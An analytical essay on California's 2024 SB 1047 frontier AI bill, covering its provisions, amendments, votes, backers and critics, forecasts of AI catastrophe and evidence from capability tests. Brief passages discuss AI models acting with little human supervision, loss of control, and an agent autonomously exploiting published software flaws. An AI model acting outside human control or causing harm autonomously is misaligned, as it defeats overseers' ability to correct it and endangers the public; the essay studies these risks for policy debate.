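# The argument that SB 1047 regulated speculative harms: what AI researchers and investors said against California's 2024 AI safety bill, and how it holds up

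## What would SB 1047 have required, and who opposed it?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, or weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions, before training and before release, against a short list of catastrophes such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack on infrastructure.

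Well-known AI researchers, venture capitalists, trade associations and several Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047. Part of their case was the speculative-harms argument, that law should not be based on AI catastrophes for which there is not yet adequate evidence. They also argued that the bill would hold back models that anyone can download, and that the law should regulate how people use AI instead of the models themselves. The bill's text changed ten times in seven months, so how well these objections fit depends on which version each critic was addressing.

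### The models and the harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models". A model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOPs (a hundred trillion trillion), and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change what it does, would also have created a new covered model if the original model was covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

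From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the two computing thresholds each year, but not the dollar thresholds. Those would have been adjusted only for inflation, so only the Legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

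Most of the duties also applied to "covered model derivatives," which included exact copies of a covered model, copies altered without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with a smaller amount of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning provision appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning stayed below the computing threshold and yet cost more than $10 million, which excludes the cheap modifications most people would make. The Legislature probably did not intend this, since it also required developers to test for the risks of later modification.

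The catastrophes themselves went under the name "critical harm", of which the text lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- the same toll from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a person;
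- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had made no material contribution. These exceptions roughly test for marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the organisations that sponsored the bill, explained the words "ordinary person" with an example in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The bill would still cover a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers, even though every paper was public.

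In an August 23 floor alert, *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of other business groups objected that the bill's definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign could have qualified only if it killed large numbers of people or did roughly half a billion dollars in damage.

### The duties and their enforcement

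Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. It would also have needed to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying it out, and the developer would have had to publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

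The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. Before doing so, a developer would have had to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Critics called the provision a kill switch, and they disagreed with the sponsors about what it meant for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

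Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it commercially.

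After release the duties continued:

- From January 1, 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. (The June version of the bill had put outside audits off until 2028.)
- Within 30 days of first release, and every year afterwards, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. It had to estimate the harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them.
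- Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The bill would have protected employees from retaliation if they went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection applied to warnings about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it was not a covered model and the employer had broken no law. Companies would have had to give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints and update the person who complained on the investigation at least once a month. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing service for researchers and start-ups, which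 would be set up once the state budget funded it.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, or a court order to stop a violation.

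SB 1047's central duties would have required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary legal standard of prudent conduct. The bill listed factors for courts to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition claimed that developers would be liable for failing to "guarantee against harmful uses" by others. That overstates the duty, since a developer who took reasonable care would not have broken it even if someone misused the model. The coalition made a stronger point when it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out later misuse by a stranger. The listed factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so courts would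 have had to decide that question.

### Versions, votes and the timing of the criticism

FastDemocracy's bill log, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows that few legislators voted against the bill until late August. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. The first two Assembly committees approved it 8–0 in June and 9–1 in July. The Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3 on August 15 with extensive amendments, which were published on August 19, and final changes followed on August 22. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. (Some early reports differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*,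 from Wiener's office, gave the Senate vote as 29–9.) Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the final Senate vote, arguing in part that it selected models by size and ignored where people deployed them.

The debate over SB 1047 has two parts, before and after the amendments of August 15. Calvin's overview, compared with the June analysis and the enrolled text, shows the main differences between the two versions of the bill.

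| Point | Before August 15 | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General, with no new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
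| Fine-tuning that makes a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |
| Civil penalties for developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Specific tests | In the protocol, before training | On record before release |
| Protocols and audit reports | To the Frontier Model Division | Public in redacted form; full copies to the Attorney General on request |
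| Court orders | Full shutdown and deletion among the listed remedies | No explicit mention of either |

Calvin said the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. He thereby partly conceded the critics' objection that developers could not give assurances about a technology they did not fully understand.

The best-known attack from investors came before these changes, in a long letter that Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm also known as a16z, sent Wiener on August 2. The firm was replying to a letter in which he had called some of its public statements misleading. Two weeks later, the amendments made moot its objections to the perjury penalty, the Frontier Model Division's discretion, the lack of a cost floor for fine-tuning, and court-ordered deletion. The firm also warned that competitors could obtain confidential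 safety reports through public records requests, but the enrolled text exempts the protocols and audit reports from such requests. Other objections applied just as much to the final bill. The firm argued that the shutdown requirement was too heavy, that the wording was too vague, that California was burdening commerce in other states, and that federal law already punished people who build weapons of mass destruction or mount large cyberattacks.

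Four days after that letter, Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in Fortune that the bill, though well meant, would damage American AI. She too was writing about the earlier text. Andrew Ng's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) appeared in TIME on August 29, the day of the final Senate vote, and Yann LeCun, another prominent opponent, posted against the bill in September. Both could have read the amended version. An objection to the perjury penalty that was accurate in early August was therefore out of date in September. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had seen the amendments when it wrote on August 23. It acknowledged that they "touched on certain concerns" but remained opposed, arguing that no redrafting could repair a bill that regulated the technology itself.

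### The two camps and their interests

Li is a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford University's Human-Centered AI institute. She had also founded a start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, and Newsom wanted her to lead a group of researchers who would propose guardrails for future legislation (Fortune, 2024). The journalist Garrison Lovely, who sided with the bill's supporters, pointed out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her company, and that members of Congress who cited her article against the bill had not mentioned the company. Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, ran a fund that builds and finances AI start-ups. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a direct stake in rules on open-weight models because it releases its Llama models for anyone to download.

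Andreessen Horowitz said in its letter that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models. OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. So did nine Democratic members of Congress from California, including former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

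Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun, supported the bill. Hinton, who had worked on AI at Google, wanted legislation "with real teeth". Bengio (2024), also writing in Fortune, called the bill "technically sound" and a reasonable step for both safety and innovation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, supported it too. The bill's sponsors, the groups that promoted it in the Legislature, were Economic Security California Action, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Elon Musk, owner of the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic, which trains models of the kind the bill targeted, also supported it.

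In July, Fortune (2024) described the fight as one between AI safety experts and leading venture capitalists. The law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, accused powerful technology companies of trying to defeat the bill while claiming to support safety. The bill's supporters also had interests at stake. Organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risk gain standing and donations when legislators take that risk seriously, and compulsory yearly audits would have created paid work for people who test models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company in that business, Gray Swan, and gave up his stake after the bill's opponents drew attention to it. Some critics also suspected that large developers welcomed rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, though OpenAI's opposition to the bill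 does not fit that theory well.

Readers have reason to check a claim when the person making it has money or reputation at stake, because that person may pick convenient facts or read an ambiguous clause in the way that suits them. That interest matters most when outsiders have to take the speaker's word, as with a firm's prediction that its companies will leave the state, and much less when anyone can test the claim against public evidence.

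Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its letter that the fine-tuning rule applied regardless of cost, which was true until the August amendments added the $10 million floor. Its claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law was a poor one. The June text already limited the word "developer" to people who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the computing threshold, and the main safety duties fell on developers.

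## Which forecasts of catastrophe were on the table in 2024?

Supporters of SB 1047 and others worried about AI had made three kinds of forecast by 2024. Some said models would soon gain dangerous abilities, such as guiding a user through the hard parts of making a biological weapon. Some warned that people would then use those abilities to do mass harm. Others estimated the chance that AI would one day wipe out humanity. The same person often held all three views, so critics could easily treat them as one. But the forecasts cover different time spans and rest on different evidence, and the bill relied mostly on the first two.

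### Dangerous capabilities and their misuse

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most specific forecast to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023, half a year before Wiener introduced the bill. The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) lists bias, misinformation and privacy as existing problems. Amodei warned that within two to three years, AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it "to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". He considered losing control of highly autonomous systems, which at the extreme could threaten all of humanity, a long-term risk. He asked the senators to concentrate on the two-to-three-year risks, which he said in his spoken remarks had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered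 Weapons* (2023).

Amodei based his forecast about biology on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the study found that models could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei argued that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two or three years later, between July 2025 and July 2026, suggested a "substantial risk" that they would "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. He did not quantify the risk. The spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* omits the condition about safeguards.

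Thirteen months later, on August 21, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. In the letter, which Amodei signed, the company said its work with outside experts on biology and hacking pointed to a growing danger of serious misuse, possibly "in as little as 1-3 years". That meant between August 2025 and August 2027, so the earliest date had barely moved since the testimony. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It also said that the federal government might in theory be better placed to handle national security risks, but that it doubted Congress would act in time.

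The academics who backed the bill were less precise about dates. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of attacks on critical infrastructure and of dangerous weapons in their August 7 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, and said that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They admitted that the risks' nature and timing were uncertain, but considered them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests. They were more specific in predicting that rejecting the bill would look like a worse mistake "within a year", once more capable models were out.

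They were replying to investors who had called the feared scenarios science fiction. If that were true, they wrote, companies should not mind being held accountable for preventing them. This argument is weak because a company would pay for audits and record-keeping whether or not the danger was real.

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill on September 9. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quoted the statement's central forecast, that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and easier access to biological weapons. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI. People inside these companies can see models before the public does, and the OpenAI staff who signed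 contradicted their employer's position on the bill. But the passages Axios quoted included no date more exact than "soon", no probability and no test results.

These documents predicted that models would make attacks easier, but none predicted an attack. They left open how many people would try one, how many of those could get the materials and do the laboratory work, and how many would succeed. Amodei came closest to addressing these questions when he said that more capable AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". That is plausible, since some people who want to do mass harm presumably lack only the skill, but he did not estimate how many such people there are. A critic could therefore have accepted these supporters' predictions about the models and still doubted that mass casualties would follow.

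### Estimates of human extinction

The best-known warning about extinction is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Many prominent researchers and the heads of major AI companies, including Amodei, signed it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes its opening as "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability or date. The Center's political arm later sponsored SB 1047, which helps explain why opponents connected the bill with extinction.

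The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while LeCun thought it was effectively zero. Researchers used surveys to find out what the rest of the field thought. The largest, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), was run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the group emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

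Each person who reached the extinction questions saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The other two added a cause or a time limit.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
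| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more. Concern about extinction was therefore common among the researchers who answered, which is a good reason not to call it fringe. The numbers are much less reliable. Extinction caused by people losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the second row should not be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high.

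Grace and colleagues pointed out such problems themselves. Their respondents were AI experts with no known skill at forecasting, and small changes in wording often changed the answers. They cited a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart depending on how researchers asked the question. They also checked whether the people who replied differed from those who did not, and found no sign of a difference that would have changed the results much.

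Another survey question was much closer to the subject of the bill. Seventy-three percent of respondents thought that AI letting "dangerous groups make powerful tools", such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. This is better evidence for SB 1047 than the extinction figures, though it measures concern rather than probability, and people can be very concerned about an unlikely event. Thirty years is also ten times as long as Amodei's horizon. The survey gives the critics some support too, since about 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

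The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats. The others were "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-range events unusually well. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published in July 2023, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

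These totals cover every cause, though people sometimes quote them as estimates of the danger from AI. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a page with machine-written summaries. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind.

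There are reasons to doubt both groups. According to figures from the full report, which readers cited in comments on the institute's announcement, about 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement already worried about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, and the ones who stayed may have been the most committed.

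The superforecasters' advantage was their record on questions that resolved within about two years, but that record did not help them much with AI. The institute later found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated how fast models would improve on standard tests, the superforecasters by more. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

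### Which of these forecasts the bill relied on

The Legislature's findings, at the start of the enrolled bill, deal with capability and misuse. The Legislature warned that people could use future AI, if it is not under proper human control, to create "novel threats", including weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. The bill's duties had a similar focus, since a developer's obligations before release would have begun with assessing what its model could do.

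An early version of the bill depended even more plainly on capability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as built around "hazardous capability", meaning that a model could be used to cause one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. An ability counted even if it would appear only after someone modified the model. The final text dropped the term but kept the developer's duty to test for such abilities and the exclusion for harm resulting from information that was already public.

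The bill's definition of critical harms did not mention extinction. Extinction would have qualified as a grave harm of at least comparable severity, but the definition did not depend on anyone believing in that risk. A cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million of damage was enough, even if it killed nobody. Someone who shared LeCun's estimate of zero for the risk of extinction could still have thought that a model might help criminals shut down a power grid. It was also possible to think extinction fairly likely and oppose the bill, for instance because a reporting law in one state seemed a poor defence against it.

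The bill's harms also included grave damage done by a model acting with little human supervision, rather than by people misusing it. That clause and the duty to report a model that acted without a user's request address a small-scale version of the loss of control that Amodei had treated as a long-term risk. In 2023 he described most AI systems as "passive" programs that merely conversed with users, so there was less evidence for the forecast behind this part of the bill. By August 2024, Bengio and colleagues could point out that companies were building agents, which take actions with little human direction.

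### What tests of models had shown by September 2024

Outsiders could not easily judge Anthropic's study with the biosecurity experts. Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. Secrecy is sensible when the subject is how to make a weapon, but it left the public to rely on the company's account of the result. The testimony also did not compare people using a model with people using only a search engine, which is the comparison needed to show marginal risk.

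Two studies from January 2024 did make that comparison. At RAND, an American policy research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams playing attackers plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Their report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks involved in making a biological threat. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but the differences were not statistically significant. The critics could fairly cite both studies as evidence that the models of the time added little.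 The results do not show that the models added nothing, because small samples can miss a real effect, or what better models would do. Neither study had participants carry out the laboratory work, where an attacker might fail even with a good plan.

The early results on hacking were more striking, though narrow. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4-based program on 15 known software flaws. It exploited 87 percent of them when given their public descriptions and 7 percent without them. GPT-4 was much better at exploiting published flaws than at finding flaws itself. Published flaws are still a risk, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. But breaking into a website or open-source software falls far short of causing $500 million of damage to a power or water system, and 15 flaws is a small sample.

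OpenAI published the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests, on September 12, 2024, less than three weeks before the veto. o1 was a new model trained to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. It rated o1 medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, up from low for GPT-4o a month earlier. It also rated o1 medium for persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and the ability to act on its own.

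OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company did not think o1 enabled non-experts to create one, since that takes hands-on laboratory skill. This assessment fitted both the supporters' claim that the danger was growing and the critics' claim that it had not arrived. OpenAI was also judging its own product under rules it had written, which allowed the release of a model rated medium.

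Supporters had to extrapolate from results like these to forecast a catastrophe within a few years, and Amodei set out the steps. In his testimony he estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year, which comes to about 32-fold after two years at the low end and 8,000-fold after three years at the high end. He added that he had watched abilities improve smoothly with these inputs since 2018, and that tasks thought impossible for AI often became routine within a couple of years. Since models could already supply some of the missing steps in 2023, he saw a substantial risk that much stronger ones would supply the rest without safeguards.

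The growth rates were the firmest part of this argument. But they don't establish how much more training it takes to turn unreliable advice about a pathogen into reliable advice, or whether the missing steps are a matter of knowledge. If those steps depend on practice at a laboratory bench, a better-informed model may help less than the trend suggests. Amodei also conceded that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy", and that it was hard to know what bad behaviour a model was capable of without releasing it widely.

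The critics had a similar difficulty, because the weak results of early 2024 came from models that already existed, while Amodei's forecast was about models of 2025 and 2026. SB 1047 was also aimed at future models, and none of the published tests involved a model known to be large enough for the bill to cover.

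## What did the critics mean by calling the harms speculative?

Opponents of SB 1047 called the harms it aimed at speculative, hypothetical, theoretical or science fiction, and mostly treated these words as interchangeable. They were making four different claims:

- the harm has never happened;
- present AI, and any AI likely to exist soon, cannot cause it;
- nobody can estimate its probability well enough to base a law on the estimate;
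- attention to it comes at the expense of harms that people already suffer.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs different evidence. Some are also hard to reconcile. For example, someone who thinks nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe has no grounds for being sure that it is close to zero.

### The harm has not happened

Eight business and policy groups made this claim most plainly in August 2024, in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, had made much the same argument in an August 7 letter to Wiener, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models (House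 Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

The critics were right that these harms had not yet happened, and that matters because legislators usually learn from accidents. After a bridge collapses, investigators can find out who was careless and which precaution would have prevented it, and the law can then require that precaution. Without a first case, nobody knows whether the weak point will be the AI developer, the laboratory that sold the materials or the power company with outdated software. A rule written in advance may put the burden on the wrong party.

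But the absence of a catastrophe by then was weak evidence that the danger was small, because ChatGPT had been public for less than two years. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe were 20 percent a year. The chance of two years without one would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.2 percent, it would be 99.6 percent. Two years without a catastrophe would be likely in either case.

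Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. The example is more complicated than they suggest, because engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights and some advised against launching in the cold. They had evidence of danger before the disaster, which is roughly what the bill's supporters claimed to have for AI.

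Wiener relied on this kind of evidence when he answered Lofgren on August 11. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as possible threats from their models, and that the federal standards agency, NIST, had recommended testing for them. He also cited specialists who had tested recent models and found them improving quickly. He wrote that the bill was about engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, regardless of one's views on machines taking over the world.

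He was right about the bill, since its definition of critical harm did not depend on extinction. His evidence was weaker than he made it sound. Warnings from companies and agencies show that informed people are worried, but the controlled studies of early 2024 found no clear benefit to attackers.

### Near-term AI cannot cause it

On September 11, two days after employees of the leading AI companies publicly backed the bill, LeCun replied on X. VentureBeat reported that he accused many of the bill's supporters of a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience, their naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and their "wild overestimates" of their employers' lead.

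This point has some merit. People often join an AI company because they expect fast progress, they hear the same from colleagues every day, and many own shares that will be worth more if they are right. Their forecasts could be too high even if they are sincere.

But LeCun's reasons explain why the supporters might be wrong without showing that they are. Inexperience is also a poor explanation for the views of Bengio or of Hinton, who had endorsed the employees' statement the day before. Testing a model is a more useful way to learn whether it can help someone make a pathogen than studying the careers of the people worried about it.

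The groups that signed the NetChoice letter quoted a summary of a study which concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills", and so posed no existential threat. If the study is right, it is a reason to worry less about a model turning against its makers, but it has little bearing on misuse. A criminal who asks a model for help with a virus already intends harm, and the model would need only what it learned in training to help.

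Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, also cited research in their August 19 letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). As an example of a debunked claim about AI, they gave "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that the sudden jumps come largely from how researchers score the tests, and that other scores show smooth improvement. This is a good reason to distrust some dramatic claims, but it does not help the critics much, because smooth improvement is easier to extrapolate than sudden jumps, and Amodei had based his forecast on extrapolation.

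Two months earlier, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* had answered a claim like LeCun's, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as a human expert at practically any mental task, was decades away. Bengio agreed that the systems of 2024 reasoned and planned less well than people. But he said that most AI researchers, himself included, had not expected anything like ChatGPT for decades, and that laws and treaties take years to put in place. He also complained that sceptics often talk as though AI will stay at its present level.

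Researchers who were wrong by decades in one direction could be wrong in the other, and Bengio acknowledged that progress might also stall. A bigger problem is that the bill did not depend on AGI, so LeCun could have been right that human-level AI was far off and still wrong about misuse. Many opponents did not distinguish the risks of human-level AI from those of misuse. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quoted one opponent who blamed the regulation of AI research on "existential risks" promoted by "a handful of delusional think tanks".

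### Nobody can estimate its probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They argued that a government should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so anyone who wants it to act on a probability of human extinction from AI should be able to explain where the number comes from. They could think of only three ways to estimate that probability.

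The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called the reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

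A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Scientists have no similar theory or data for AI, because the danger depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.

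That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower than that, too low to distinguish from zero on the institute's graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to show why trusting the forecasters with the best records would not settle this. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. The other knows it too, but never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so overestimates every very rare event. They calculated that being 95 percent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which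 averages the squared errors.

These figures are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If they answer the same ones and the other assumptions stay the same, a rough calculation lowers the number of questions needed to about a hundred thousand under the logarithmic rule. That is still far more than any real forecaster has answered, so the conclusion holds. Someone can be excellent at predicting elections and still give a 1 percent chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, and you couldn't tell from their score.

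Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm that later fought SB 1047, had made a simpler objection a year earlier. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he called the fear that AI would decide to kill humanity unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near. He said the only answer he got was that nobody could prove it would not happen. His complaint is fair, because nobody can prove that about any technology. But he also offered no test for his own view that AI cannot have goals because it is not alive.

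Andreessen discussed people's misuse of AI separately, and misuse is much easier to test. A controlled trial can disprove, for example, the claim that a model helps people without specialist training complete steps in making a pathogen that they cannot complete with the internet alone. The RAND and OpenAI studies of early 2024 were related trials. SB 1047 would have required developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, which is one way to answer Andreessen's question about how to know when danger is near.

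Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also much stronger against the extinction estimates than against the bill. They accepted forecasts of AI capabilities, because forecasters can build a track record on them, and the bill relied mostly on such forecasts. The bill's other harms also have at least a few precedents. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and the sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. These attacks show that such harms are possible without AI, but they give little idea of how much more often the harms would happen with it, which was still guesswork in 2024.

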